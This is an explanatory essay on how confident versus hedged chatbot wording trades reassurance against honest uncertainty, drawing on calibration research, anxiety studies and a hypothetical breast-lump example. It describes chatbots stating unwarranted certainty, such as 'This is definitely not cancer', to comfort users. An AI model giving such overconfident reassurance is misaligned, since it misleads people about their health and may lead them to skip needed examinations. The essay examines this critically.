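# Confident wording as comfort, and its conflict with honest uncertainty in AI answers

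## What it means to sound certain

Verbal certainty is how sure a statement sounds from its wording, regardless of the evidence for it. People judge it in doctors, witnesses and weather forecasters, and now in AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. They use it to decide how far to rely on an answer, but the wording can also calm or alarm them. These effects conflict when the person asking is afraid and the honest answer is uncertain, because confident wording may comfort them but overstate what is known.

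Suppose a woman finds a new lump in her breast and describes it to a chatbot. Most breast lumps are not cancer, but a lump is the most common first symptom of breast cancer, and the chatbot cannot tell from a typed description whether hers is cancer. Patient.info's *Breast Lumps and Breast Examination*, an article for health professionals, treats the fear of cancer as understandable and stresses careful examination. Suppose also that of a hundred women who would describe a lump in exactly these words, ninety do not have cancer (the figure is invented).

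The chatbot might reply, "This is not cancer," "This is probably not cancer," or "This is definitely not cancer, so please stop worrying." The evidence behind all three replies is the same, and only the one with "probably" reports it correctly. The other two make the same claim about the lump, which is false for ten of the hundred women. The word "definitely" adds only a claim about how sure the speaker is, and that claim is also false here.

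The replies may rank differently by how well they ease the woman's worry. The emphatic reply probably brings the fastest relief, and the flat "This is not cancer" may do nearly as well. "Probably" leaves open the possibility of cancer, and a frightened reader may take in little else. It also leaves her a reason to have the lump examined, which the emphatic reply removes. The polling company Gallup found that 14% of Americans who had recently used AI for health information or advice had skipped a visit to a doctor or other provider in the past 30 days because of it. Some of those visits were surely unnecessary, and the figure doesn't show how confident the answers sounded. For the ten women with cancer, though, a skipped visit is the harm a comforting reply can do.

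### Hedges, intensifiers and plain statements

A hedge is wording that weakens a claim, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". An intensifier is wording that strengthens one, such as "definitely". A plain statement has neither. (Some research papers use "weakener" and "strengthener" for the first two.)

A plain statement, with no hedge or intensifier, sounds nearly as certain as an emphatic one. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had AI models word a single fact at several levels of confidence. One such fact was that the musician Ken Noda was 20 when the Reagans invited him to perform at the White House. Of ten sentences that a model wrote to express high confidence, eight were plain statements, and the other two only added "exactly" or "precisely". "Likely" and "as far as I know" appeared one level down, "my best guess" below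 that, and "there's a chance" lower still. Although models wrote these sentences, the pattern matches ordinary usage, since someone who says "He was 20" gives the impression of knowing it. A chatbot can therefore sound very sure just by leaving out hedges.

A plain statement doesn't have to overclaim. "About nine in ten lumps like this are not cancer, and an examination will show whether yours is" contains no hedge, but it is correct because it states the uncertainty directly. Hedged wording can still go beyond the evidence. The medical journal editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) lists among chatbot failures a suggestion that heartburn was likely to be benign, made without considering the patient's history. Even with the word "likely," the answer claimed more than the chatbot's information supported. Unwarranted certainty is therefore wording that is surer than the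 speaker's evidence or record of accuracy supports. Finding it requires comparing the wording with the evidence, not just counting hedges.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the speaker is right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and labels each one "90% sure". If 90 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. One answer is not enough to judge calibration, because even a well-calibrated speaker who is 90% sure will be wrong about one time in ten.

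Researchers often reduce the whole record to one number, the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, measure the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, n is the total, and an error of zero is perfect. If the model above also labeled 100 answers "60% sure" and got 55 right, the two gaps would be 0.20 and 0.05, and the error would be 0.125.

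To apply this to ordinary sentences, researchers have to turn hedges into numbers. Tao and colleagues trained a small program on human ratings to do so, then put short factual questions to a range of models from 2025. Without instructions about hedging, the confidence of the models' wording was far from their actual accuracy. On one hard question set, the error was 0.47 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.54 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, both since replaced by newer models. When the researchers told the models to hedge if unsure, Claude Sonnet 4's error fell to 0.20, while GPT-5's hardly changed. The instruction supplied no new facts about the questions, so Claude Sonnet 4 could already match its wording to its accuracy better than it did by default.

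Calibration is easy to confuse with accuracy, which is how often the answers are right. A model can be right 95% of the time and still be badly calibrated if it qualifies every answer with "possibly". A model that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell which answers to distrust. The model would have to express more confidence when it is right than when it is wrong, an ability that researchers score separately.

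An answer's wording can also differ from the model's own internal doubt. This doubt need not be a feeling. One common way to estimate it is to ask the model the same question many times and see whether the answers agree. Suppose that in ten attempts a model classifies the woman's lump as harmless six times and as cancer four times, and the reply she happens to receive is a flat "harmless". If the lump does prove harmless, the reply was accurate, but its wording concealed a nearly even split. If a model instead gives the same wrong answer all ten times and states it flatly, its wording matches its internal state but still misleads people.

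The difference matters when studies seem to disagree. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) found that models' hedges did not track the consistency of their repeated answers, whatever the prompt. Tao and colleagues report that careful prompting can work well, but they measured hedges against whether the answers were correct, so both findings could be true.

### How listeners read a hedge

A hedge is an imprecise signal even when the speaker chooses it honestly, because people attach different probabilities to the same words. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "I believe the answer is apple", which they say a reader could reasonably take to mean 30% or 70%. Their data also suggest that readers disagree. They paid online workers to rate the confidence of 10,000 sentences from 0 to 100, with five workers rating each sentence. They then discarded every rating more than one standard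 deviation from the average that careful workers had given for that level of confidence, which left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings.

Some of the loss comes from carelessness, such as workers giving a score of 100 to sentences that declined to answer. But this kind of filter also removes sincere readers who take "probably" to mean an unusually high or low probability, so the remaining scores overstate how much readers agree. The researchers concede that a single average is a poor summary and suggest recording the full spread of readings for each hedge.

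The reply to the woman with the lump, "probably not cancer," therefore has no fixed meaning. The speaker may mean 90% while one reader understands 95% and another 60%. The reply would then be about right for the first reader and much too gloomy for the second, and no adverb could be calibrated for both. A number would be clearer, but people seldom talk in percentages or ask a chatbot for them.

### Relief as a product

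An answer can give a user relief as well as information, and the user may value that relief and return for it. Here, "emotional product" means this relief, whether or not anything is sold. The three replies about the lump use the same evidence but differ a good deal in how much relief they are likely to bring.

Some users report getting relief from chatbots. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), a research centre at Elon University, surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. It found that 51% agreed that talking to AI helps them feel better when they are stressed or upset, and 24% would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters. The centre's full report, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), describes chatbots as something people "talk to, confide in and return to". The respondents had already chosen to use AI in this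 way, so the figures cannot be generalised to all users. The figures also don't show what comforted people, which may have been confident wording, warmth or just the chance to put a worry into words.

When users judge an answer, they can easily mix the relief it gave them with the information it contained. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a survey of 3,488 US adults in which 47% of those who use chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% called it somewhat helpful. Few people can check a medical answer when they receive it, and "helpful" may mean that the answer was correct, clear, or reassuring.

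### How many people bring their worries to chatbots

Questions like the one about the lump are common. OpenAI analysed ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed and counted more than 230 million people a week asking about health and wellness, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that over 40 million people ask about healthcare each day. Both figures are OpenAI's counts of its own product's use, and "wellness" presumably includes many questions about diet and exercise.

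Independent surveys in the United States suggest that about a third of adults use AI for health advice. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 34% ever use chatbots for health. A quarter of all adults do so to find out what is causing their symptoms, 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor, and 18% to get information on matters they are uncomfortable talking about. The health research organisation KFF (2026) found that 32% had sought health advice from AI in the past year. Of these, 65% said a major reason was that they wanted quick advice, and 36% said it was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. One user in The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) goes to ChatGPT for a verdict before booking appointments, because "It'll let me know if something's serious or not". In the KFF poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health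 later followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who had asked about their mental health followed up with a mental health professional.

Estimates for emotional support vary more, largely because the surveys measure different things. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that one in ten US adults use chatbots for emotional support in particular, and a companion chart, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), shows that the share is twice as high among adults under 30. KFF's figure is 16% for mental health information or advice in the past year. The Elon survey found 27%, but it counted only internet users and included any social, emotional or personal use.

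Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports on a study in which almost half of the AI users in severe psychological distress turned to AI for help. According to Blizovsky (2026), writing in Hebrew for the science site Hayadan, the study surveyed 584 AI users in Israel. Of these, 29.3% had sought emotional support or help with coping from AI at least once, compared with 47% of those who reported severe distress. This is a single survey in one country, and it relies on self-reports. If the pattern holds elsewhere, the people who seek emotional support from chatbots are disproportionately those with the most to gain from a soothing answer.

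Two questions remain. The first is how people respond to hedged and confident wording, and whether anxious people respond differently. The second is how those responses affect chatbots through training. Developers train chatbots partly on which answers people preferred, so raters' preference for confident answers could carry over into the models. There is plenty of evidence that people rate expressions of doubt lower, but far less that they do so because certainty comforts them. They may instead prefer confidence because, in everyday life, people who sound sure often do know more.

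## Why uncertainty is unpleasant, and for whom

People sometimes feel better for having a definite answer, even a bad one. Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disease with no cure, and anyone with an affected parent has a 50% risk of developing it. *Understanding the decision to take the predictive test for Huntington disease* (1991) reports interviews with 40 people at that risk who had asked for the genetic test. They mainly wanted to reduce anxiety and uncertainty, and to be able to plan. Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues (1992), in *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease*, followed people for a year after testing. At the end of that year, those who had learned their risk was higher were less depressed than those whose estimated risk had not changed.

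*Into the unknown* (Carleton, 2016), a review of theories about fear and uncertainty, links the wish for certainty to prediction and control. Someone who doesn't know what is coming can't easily prepare for it. A nervous skydiver might pack a second parachute, look up how often parachutes fail, or decide not to jump, but only the last removes the uncertainty. Carleton also separates anxiety, which concerns a threat that may or may not arrive, from fear, which concerns a threat that is already present. On this view, a definite answer ends the anxiety, though bad news may replace it with fear.

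If the relief comes from closing the question, an answer can provide relief while adding very little information. Suppose the woman with the breast lump already knows that nine in ten such lumps are harmless. A chatbot that replies "This is not cancer" gives her no new evidence, because it has none. But if she believes the reply, she can stop preparing for both possibilities.

### Stress and the odds of a shock

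Rats show weaker stress responses to electric shocks when they can predict or control the timing. Such experiments mostly compare complete predictability with none at all. *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) studied the levels in between, using a guessing game played by 45 healthy adults. On each of 320 trials, a screen showed one of two rocks, and the participant guessed whether a snake was under it. Whenever there was a snake, the participant received a painful shock to the left hand. A correct guess earned five pence but did not prevent the shock, and the researchers told participants so.

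The odds changed without warning every 26 to 38 trials. In some stretches one rock hid a snake 90% of the time and the other 10%, while in others the split was 70/30 or 50/50. Because the two figures always added up to 100%, every stretch brought a shock on about half its trials, provided the two rocks appeared equally often. What varied was how well a participant could tell which trials those would be. The researchers measured this uncertainty as

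uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

where p is the probability of a shock. It is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.21 at 70% or 30%, and 0.09 at 90% or 10%. For p they used each participant's own belief, which they estimated from that person's guesses with a statistical model of learning.

Participants rated their stress 65 times during the game. Their ratings were highest when they believed they had a 50% chance of a shock, even after accounting for the previous rating and the number of recent shocks. Estimates of these beliefs predicted stress better than the true odds did. Under uncertainty, participants' pupils also widened and their skin conducted electricity better, which is a sign of bodily arousal. The pattern did not fit everyone. Of the four statistical models of the ratings that the researchers compared, the one that used this uncertainty fit best for an estimated 41% of people, more than any other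 model.

This kind of stress may be useful. People whose stress ratings tracked the uncertainty more closely also guessed better (a correlation of 0.37), and de Berker and colleagues suggest that stress helps people learn about a threat.

The experiment did not test language, because participants learned the odds from the shocks themselves and received no advice. But their stress followed their beliefs, and a sentence can change what someone believes, so wording may affect stress too. For the reader who took "probably not cancer" to mean 95%, the formula gives an uncertainty of 0.05. For the reader who took it to mean 60%, it gives 0.24, almost the maximum.

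But the formula doesn't apply directly to illness. It scores a 10% and a 90% chance of a shock the same, and hardly anyone would find a 90% chance of cancer as easy to bear as a 10% chance. The game kept the amount of pain roughly constant, whereas a higher chance of cancer means more expected harm as well as a different degree of doubt. The shocks also came within seconds, while worry about a lump can last for weeks.

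### Doubt about the outcome and doubt about the speaker

A forecaster may know a football team well and still be unable to say whether it will win on Saturday, because a goalkeeper can slip. De Berker and colleagues, who use this example, call this irreducible uncertainty. Early in the season, the forecaster may also not know how good the team is, which they call estimation uncertainty. They also measured a third kind, uncertainty about how soon the odds might change. Irreducible uncertainty predicted stress better than the other two, and it is the only kind that the formula's p × (1 − p) measures.

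An answer can express doubt about the outcome or about the speaker's own knowledge. "About nine in ten lumps like this are harmless" expresses the first, and the speaker sounds well informed. "I'm not sure, but I think it's harmless" expresses the second. "Probably" could mean either. A listener who suspects that the speaker doesn't know can ask someone better informed, but doubt about the outcome lasts until an examination or time settles it.

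The shock experiment is therefore some evidence that doubt about an outcome is unpleasant. It is much weaker evidence that hearing a speaker admit ignorance is unpleasant, because the estimation uncertainty in the game was the participants' own. A listener may take "I'm not sure" as a sign of a poor source without feeling any distress.

### Intolerance of uncertainty

People differ in how much uncertainty distresses them. Intolerance of uncertainty is a lasting tendency to find it distressing, even when the danger is small. The idea came from research on worry in the 1990s. Carleton credits a 1994 paper by Freeston and colleagues with the first definition, which covered "cognitive, emotional, and behavioral reactions to uncertainty in everyday life situations". People with generalized anxiety disorder worry excessively about many things and find it hard to stop. *Generalized anxiety disorder*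 (Dugas, Gagnon and colleagues, 1998) made intolerance of uncertainty a main feature of a model of the disorder. The model's other features were beliefs about worry, a poor approach to problems, and avoidance of upsetting thoughts.

Later definitions are narrower. According to *From Uncertainty to Anxiety*, people with a high level of the trait find a possible bad event unacceptable, however unlikely it is. If so, lowering the stated risk from 10% to 1% may do little to reassure them, because any remaining risk troubles them. An AI that has only a typed description of a lump can't honestly say the risk is zero.

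Researchers usually measure the trait with a 12-item questionnaire, shortened from a 27-item original. Scores on the two versions correlate at 0.96, according to *Is it time to stock up?*, a study of panic buying during the COVID-19 pandemic. People rate how well each statement describes them from 1 to 5, so totals run from 12 to 60. Seven items concern anxiety about what may happen, such as "Unforeseen events upset me greatly". The other five concern being unable to act. *Self-Concept Clarity and AI Anxiety in Graduate Students* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "When it's time to act, uncertainty paralyses me".

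People who score higher on intolerance of uncertainty tend to have more symptoms of several disorders, not only anxiety. Gentes and Ruscio (2011), in *A meta-analysis of the relation of intolerance of uncertainty to symptoms*, pooled earlier studies and found average correlations of 0.57 with generalised anxiety, 0.53 with depression and 0.50 with obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people have intrusive thoughts and repeat acts such as checking. A correlation of 0.57 means that the trait accounts for about a third of the variation in symptoms. McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of methodological and measurement factors on transdiagnostic associations*, found an overall correlation of 0.51 across 181 studies and 52,402 people, though results varied a good deal between studies.

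Health anxiety, the persistent fear of serious illness, fits the same pattern. In *Health anxiety among medical and non-medical university students in Palestine*, Fasfoos, Sunkrot and colleagues (2026) surveyed 484 students and found that 27.3% scored above a screening threshold for health anxiety. Each additional 5 points on the 12-item scale of intolerance of uncertainty was associated with a 29% higher prevalence of elevated health anxiety, after adjustment for factors such as sex, age and field of study. Five points is a modest difference, equal to answering one step higher on five items. Bülbül's (2025) meta-analysis of 21 studies, *Relationship Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Cyberchondria*, found a moderate link between intolerance of uncertainty and excessive, repeated online searching about health. People who find uncertainty hard to tolerate may therefore ask chatbots more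 than their share of health questions, and return with the same worry once the relief has worn off.

These are mostly correlations at a single moment, so they can't show whether the trait makes people anxious or anxiety makes doubt harder to bear. Part of the link may come from the questionnaires, because someone who agrees that unforeseen events upset them greatly is already reporting distress. Bodily measures don't always match the questionnaire results. In the shock experiment, people who scored higher on intolerance of uncertainty had smaller pupils, although pupils generally widened when the odds were uncertain.

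### The need for cognitive closure

A person can want a definite answer without being afraid. Webster and Kruglanski (1994), in *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure*, introduced a questionnaire to measure this preference. The questionnaire covers a desire for predictability, a liking for order, discomfort with ambiguity, decisiveness and closed-mindedness. A shortened Italian version, described in *Routes of Motivation*, includes the statement "Any solution to a problem is better than remaining in a state of uncertainty".

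Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, divide the need for closure into "seizing", the urge to reach an answer as soon as possible, and "freezing", the urge to keep it. They treat the need as both a stable trait and a state that circumstances can bring on. Kruglanski's web page *The Need for Closure* lists time pressure, tiredness, background noise and alcohol among those circumstances. Someone typing a question at two in the morning may want a short, firm answer mainly because they are tired.

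Need for closure and intolerance of uncertainty overlap, since both questionnaires ask about predictability and discomfort with doubt, but they differ in how people respond to that doubt. *Ambiguity and uncertainty tolerance, need for cognition, and their association with stress* quotes a closure item, "I usually make important decisions quickly and confidently", which is nearly the opposite of being paralysed by uncertainty. Berenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *Intolerance of uncertainty*, gave 239 students both questionnaires along with measures of worry, depression and personality. The intolerance items fell into four groups, including a desire for predictability and a tendency to become paralysed. These groups related differently to the other measures, so a single score can hide quite different reasons for disliking doubt.

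A frightened person wants to hear that what they fear isn't there, and may keep checking after hearing it. Someone with a high need for closure wants the question settled, ideally at once, and is likely to stop looking once it is. Both might prefer "This is not cancer" to "This is probably not cancer", but only the frightened person's preference has much to do with comfort.

### When people prefer not to know

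Many people turn down definite news. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced on condition that the results left out a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) recounts his case and combines data on 564,497 people in 25 countries. It estimates that 30% avoid medical information or are likely to, for example by refusing a test or not returning for the result. Avoidance can also be passive, as when a patient doesn't ask.

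The estimates were 24% for diabetes, 29% for cancer, 40% for Huntington's disease and 41% for Alzheimer's disease. That order suggests that people avoid news most when they can do little about it, but the Alzheimer's figure rests on three studies and could be anywhere from 2% to 81%. The Huntington's figure also limits how widely the results of Wiggins and colleagues apply, because people who take the test are largely those who wanted to know. People who would have refused it may not feel the same relief.

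Anxious people don't consistently seek answers, either. Across 19 studies, Offer and colleagues found only a weak average correlation of 0.14 between anxiety and information avoidance. Individual results ranged from −0.25 to 0.67, so in some samples the more anxious people avoided information less. Perceived stigma, low confidence in one's own ability to cope, information overload and distrust all predicted avoidance better than anxiety did. *Seeking certainty about Intolerance of Uncertainty* lists both excessive information seeking and avoidance as behaviors of people with that trait, so the same distress can lead one person to consult a chatbot and another to avoid the doctor.

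People also avoid information outside medicine. *Uncertainty about paternity* describes research which found that, after East Germany's secret police files were opened in 1991, about 40% of adult citizens believed there was a file on them, and more than half of those never read it. Some feared learning that a friend or relative had informed on them, and not looking let them keep thinking well of the people they knew.

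Uncertainty can also help people who are ill stay hopeful. *Research on the Process and Influencing Factors of Online Diabetes Information Users*, reviewing earlier work, notes that maintaining or even increasing uncertainty can make patients more optimistic and comfortable. Someone with a poor prognosis who is told "this will probably not respond to treatment" may take comfort in the word "probably". Certainty comforts people mainly when the news is good, or when bad news allows them to plan.

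### What the two traits predict

If people like confident wording because it comforts them, those who find doubt hardest to bear should like it most. Suppose people rate a hedged and a confident version of the same reassuring answer on a seven-point scale. The comfort explanation would gain support if people with a low intolerance of uncertainty rated the confident version one point higher and people with a high intolerance rated it two points higher. A one-point gap among everyone would not by itself show that comfort plays a part. If comfort is the reason, the gap should also be wider for frightening questions than for trivial ones, and it should shrink or reverse when the news is bad.

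Some evidence points the other way. Yu (2026), in *Utility judgments, risk concerns, and generative AI use intention*, surveyed 504 first-year students in China and found that those with a higher intolerance of uncertainty worried more about whether AI output was reliable. These students might distrust a chatbot that sounds too sure, or their worry about errors might make them want firm answers even more. Yu did not compare hedged with confident wording, so the survey can't show which is true.

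The need for closure, which researchers have since tested among AI users, leads to a broader prediction. People with a high need for closure should prefer confident wording more than others do, even when the question isn't frightening, and this preference should grow when they are tired or in a hurry.

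## How people judge advisers, scientists and doctors who admit doubt

People who can't check a claim for themselves often go by how sure the speaker sounds. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic. Listeners infer that a surer speaker knows more and is right more often, and they can do this without being afraid or wanting comfort. If this inference explains most of the liking for confident speakers, the relief that certainty brings may add little.

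In three experiments, Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students compare two fictional financial advisers' estimates of how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other made more extreme estimates and was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Confidence also affected how much they thought each adviser knew and, in the third experiment, how many correct calls they thought each had made.

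An adviser who gives more extreme estimates is not necessarily right more often. Suppose one adviser gives each of a hundred stocks a 70% chance of rising and another gives each a 95% chance. If seventy of the stocks rise, both advisers have called seventy correctly, but only the first gave accurate odds. A listener who prefers the second adviser is rewarding an overstatement of 25 percentage points.

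The third experiment also suggested that students with a high need for cognition, who enjoy thinking hard, preferred the overconfident adviser more strongly than other students did, which makes the preference hard to attribute to mental laziness.

### When a confident speaker is wrong

Confidence becomes a liability once listeners catch the speaker in a mistake. In two experiments reported in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney and colleagues, 2007), students judged the testimony of witnesses. A mistake damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about that point than if they had been unsure. After a mistake, the less confident witness could even seem more credible than the confident one.

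MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, asked people to choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. Whom they believed depended on how well each witness's confidence matched her accuracy, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained the choice. If both witnesses get the time of the accident wrong, for example, one who said she hadn't looked at her watch loses much less credibility than one who swore to the time.

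Judging calibration is harder than judging confidence, because the listener also has to find out whether the speaker was right. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* describes four experiments with adults and with children aged five and six. Both groups used an informant's confidence and accuracy to judge credibility, but only the adults used calibration. Even adults may miss poor calibration when it is spread over many estimates, as it was with the financial advisers, because this is much harder to notice than a single confident mistake.

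Feedback also discourages overclaiming less than these experiments might suggest. If a chatbot tells all hundred women in the invented example "This is not cancer," ninety will eventually learn that it was right. They can't know that it told the other ten the same thing, and they may trust it more next time. Only the ten women with cancer will learn that it was wrong, and some may learn this late because they believed the answer and didn't have the lump examined.

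### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

Listeners react differently when advisers doubt themselves than when they say the outcome is uncertain. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, varied the two separately in 11 experiments with 4,806 people. An adviser might express self-doubt ("I am not sure, but I think the Chicago Cubs will win") or give a probability ("There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win"). In the first six experiments, participants forecast that day's basketball or baseball games after reading advice, and the researchers told them each piece came from a different person. All the advice drew on betting markets, so it was good regardless of its wording.

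Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who began with "I am not sure", but not to those who gave a range of scores, a percentage, or a statement that one team was "more likely" to win. They rated "There is a 57% chance" above a flat prediction, and "I am X% confident" about the same as one, according to detailed results quoted in an economist's blog post, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022).

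In the last experiments, participants chose between two advisers. When the first made a flat prediction and the second gave an approximate percentage, 82.4% chose the second. When the advisers swapped styles, only 16.2% chose the second, so in each case more than four in five people picked the adviser who gave a percentage.

"Probably" was an exception, as participants rated "will probably win" below "will win" even when the adviser otherwise seemed confident. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) also notes this. It matters here because "probably" is the hedge in the short honest reply about the lump. Vagueness can't fully explain the lower ratings, since "more likely" is just as vague about the odds and didn't lower them. Perhaps listeners took "probably" as a comment on the adviser's own knowledge, whereas "more likely" compares the two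 teams.

People may rate an adviser highly without using the advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, therefore measured reliance, meaning whether people acted on an answer or agreed with it, rather than whether they said they trusted it. In 12 experiments, 17,615 people made a prediction and then saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser. In most of the experiments, they then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the one they were shown for a cash bonus. Some participants saw only the guess, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also saw a confidence interval, such as a 75% chance that the total would fall between 30 and 60.

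In 11 of the 12 experiments, people followed the advice more when it came with an interval, although not every difference was statistically significant. In the last experiment, participants guessed how many of 100 survey respondents had given a certain answer, such as preferring politics to sports. They adopted the adviser's guess over their own 34.8% of the time when it came alone, 40.6% of the time with a 75% interval and 40.8% with a wider 95% interval. They also rated the same guesses as more accurate when an interval came with them.

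Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people find uncertain forecasts more credible when they already know that the event is uncertain. People know that a favourite can lose, so an adviser who says the Cubs will definitely win seems overconfident. But a breast lump already is or isn't cancer, and a specialist can find out which. A patient may therefore expect a competent adviser to know, and may take doubt as a sign that she has asked the wrong person.

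### Doubt about facts and figures

Official statistics are closer to the case of the lump, since they describe something already true, even if nobody can measure it exactly. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments on such statistics with 4,249 people, and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the United Kingdom, the number of tigers in India, or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read instead that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

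The range had no significant effect on trust in the figure, but the sentence lowered that trust by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. It also lowered trust in the report's writers, though by much less. The researchers then pooled the four online experiments. The effects below are in standard deviations, and a minus sign means trust fell.

| How the text expressed doubt | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
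|---|---|---|
| A numerical range around the figure | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence saying the figure was uncertain | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Every effect was distinguishable from zero except the effect of the range on trust in the source. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports two later studies in which a general statement of doubt also lowered trust in the information more than a range did. The general statement lowered trust in the source in only one of the two.

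Surprisingly, readers in the second experiment judged the figure about equally uncertain whether they were told it could be "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower. The word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but it also failed to convey doubt, since readers who saw it thought the figure no less certain than did readers who saw the number alone.

On the BBC website, 1,531 readers rated an article about a rise in unemployment to 3.9%. Neither "an estimated 3.9%" nor the same phrase followed by a range of 3.7% to 4.1% significantly changed their trust in the figure or in the statisticians. This result is encouraging for the use of ranges, but the test did not include the full sentence of doubt that had lowered trust in earlier online testing.

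Some loss of trust is reasonable. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that readers who had never considered that unemployment figures contain errors ought to trust them a little less when they learn this. But a sentence saying that a figure is uncertain reduces trust more than a numerical range does, probably because the range limits how large the error might be, while the sentence leaves readers to guess.

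Neither form of doubt significantly affected how readers said they felt, in the first experiment or on the BBC website. Readers in the first experiment trusted a number less without feeling measurably worse, which is hard to explain if doubt lowers trust mainly by upsetting people. But a statistic about tigers doesn't threaten its readers, and doubt about their own health may affect them differently.

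### Ranges, gaps and disagreements

Speakers can admit quite different things when they admit doubt. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, sorted 68 experiments with 38,947 participants by the kind of uncertainty in the message:

- Technical uncertainty is a range, a probability or a margin of error.
- Deficient uncertainty is a known gap in knowledge, as in "more research is still needed".
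- Scientific uncertainty is the general point that today's best knowledge may change.
- Consensus uncertainty is disagreement among experts or between studies.

Most of the findings of lower credibility or belief in Gustafson and Rice's review came from experiments on disagreement, and no experiment found that disagreement helped. Admitting gaps in knowledge helped in some experiments and hurt in others, and researchers had rarely tested the effect of saying that knowledge may change. Gustafson and Rice conclude that technical uncertainty had only positive or null effects, but their table of studies includes a partial exception. Johnson and Slovic (1995) found that giving ranges for chemical risks raised trust in the source but lowered its perceived expertise. A speaker can evidently seem more honest and less competent at the same time, which a single question about "trust" may not detect.

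Disagreement among experts may be especially damaging because listeners learn that some qualified person rejects the claim, which they don't learn from a range. A chatbot user who asks the same question twice and gets "harmless" and then "cancer" is in a similar position, even if neither answer contains a hedge.

Gustafson and Rice (2019) tested all four kinds of uncertainty on a national sample of 2,247 Americans in an earlier experiment, *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*. Only disagreement did any harm, and only for climate change, not for the labelling of genetically modified food or for machinery hazards.

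The 2020 review counted significant results but did not estimate the average effect size, and many of the experiments were small. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, pooled 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations, while disagreement had a negative effect of 0.12. Both effects are tiny. Guo and colleagues contrast both technical uncertainty and disagreement with admitted gaps, so ranges may not be as harmless as the earlier count suggests.

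Comparisons between studies are also rough, because researchers don't agree on how to measure uncertainty. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) identified 68 different measures in 58 studies.

### Doctors who admit doubt

Gustafson and Rice left out private conversations, including those between doctors and patients. There is less evidence on these conversations. For *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care*, Cox, Miller and colleagues (2021) searched three decades of research on how family doctors communicate doubt about a diagnosis. They found only 16 relevant papers, with mixed evidence on how communicating doubt affects patients.

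In one of those papers, a British questionnaire study, Ogden and colleagues (2002) asked family doctors and patients how 14 signs of doubt would affect a patient's confidence. Six were things a doctor might say, such as "I do not know", "I need to find out more" and "let's see what happens" (all six are listed in *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine*, by Bhise, Rajan and colleagues, 2017). The other eight were things a doctor might do, such as looking something up in a book or on a computer, asking a colleague, or referring the patient to a hospital.

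Spoken doubt damaged patients' confidence most, and phrases such as "Let's see what happens" were among the worst. Patients rated these phrases as more harmful than the doctors expected. Looking something up seemed harmless or even helpful. A doctor who consults a book admits ignorance as plainly as one who says "I need to find out more", but the patient can see the doctor already doing something about it. Acting didn't always help, though, since both patients and doctors thought that asking a nurse for advice would reduce confidence. Patients may have taken that as a sign that the doctor knew less than a doctor should.

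Patients who expected the most damage tended to be younger and of lower social class, and had known their doctor for less time. The link with time fits the work on witnesses. A patient of twenty years has seen which of the doctor's confident statements held up and can treat "I don't know" as a sign of good calibration, while a new patient has only the doctor's words to go by. But the participants were imagining how they would react, and may respond differently to an actual doctor.

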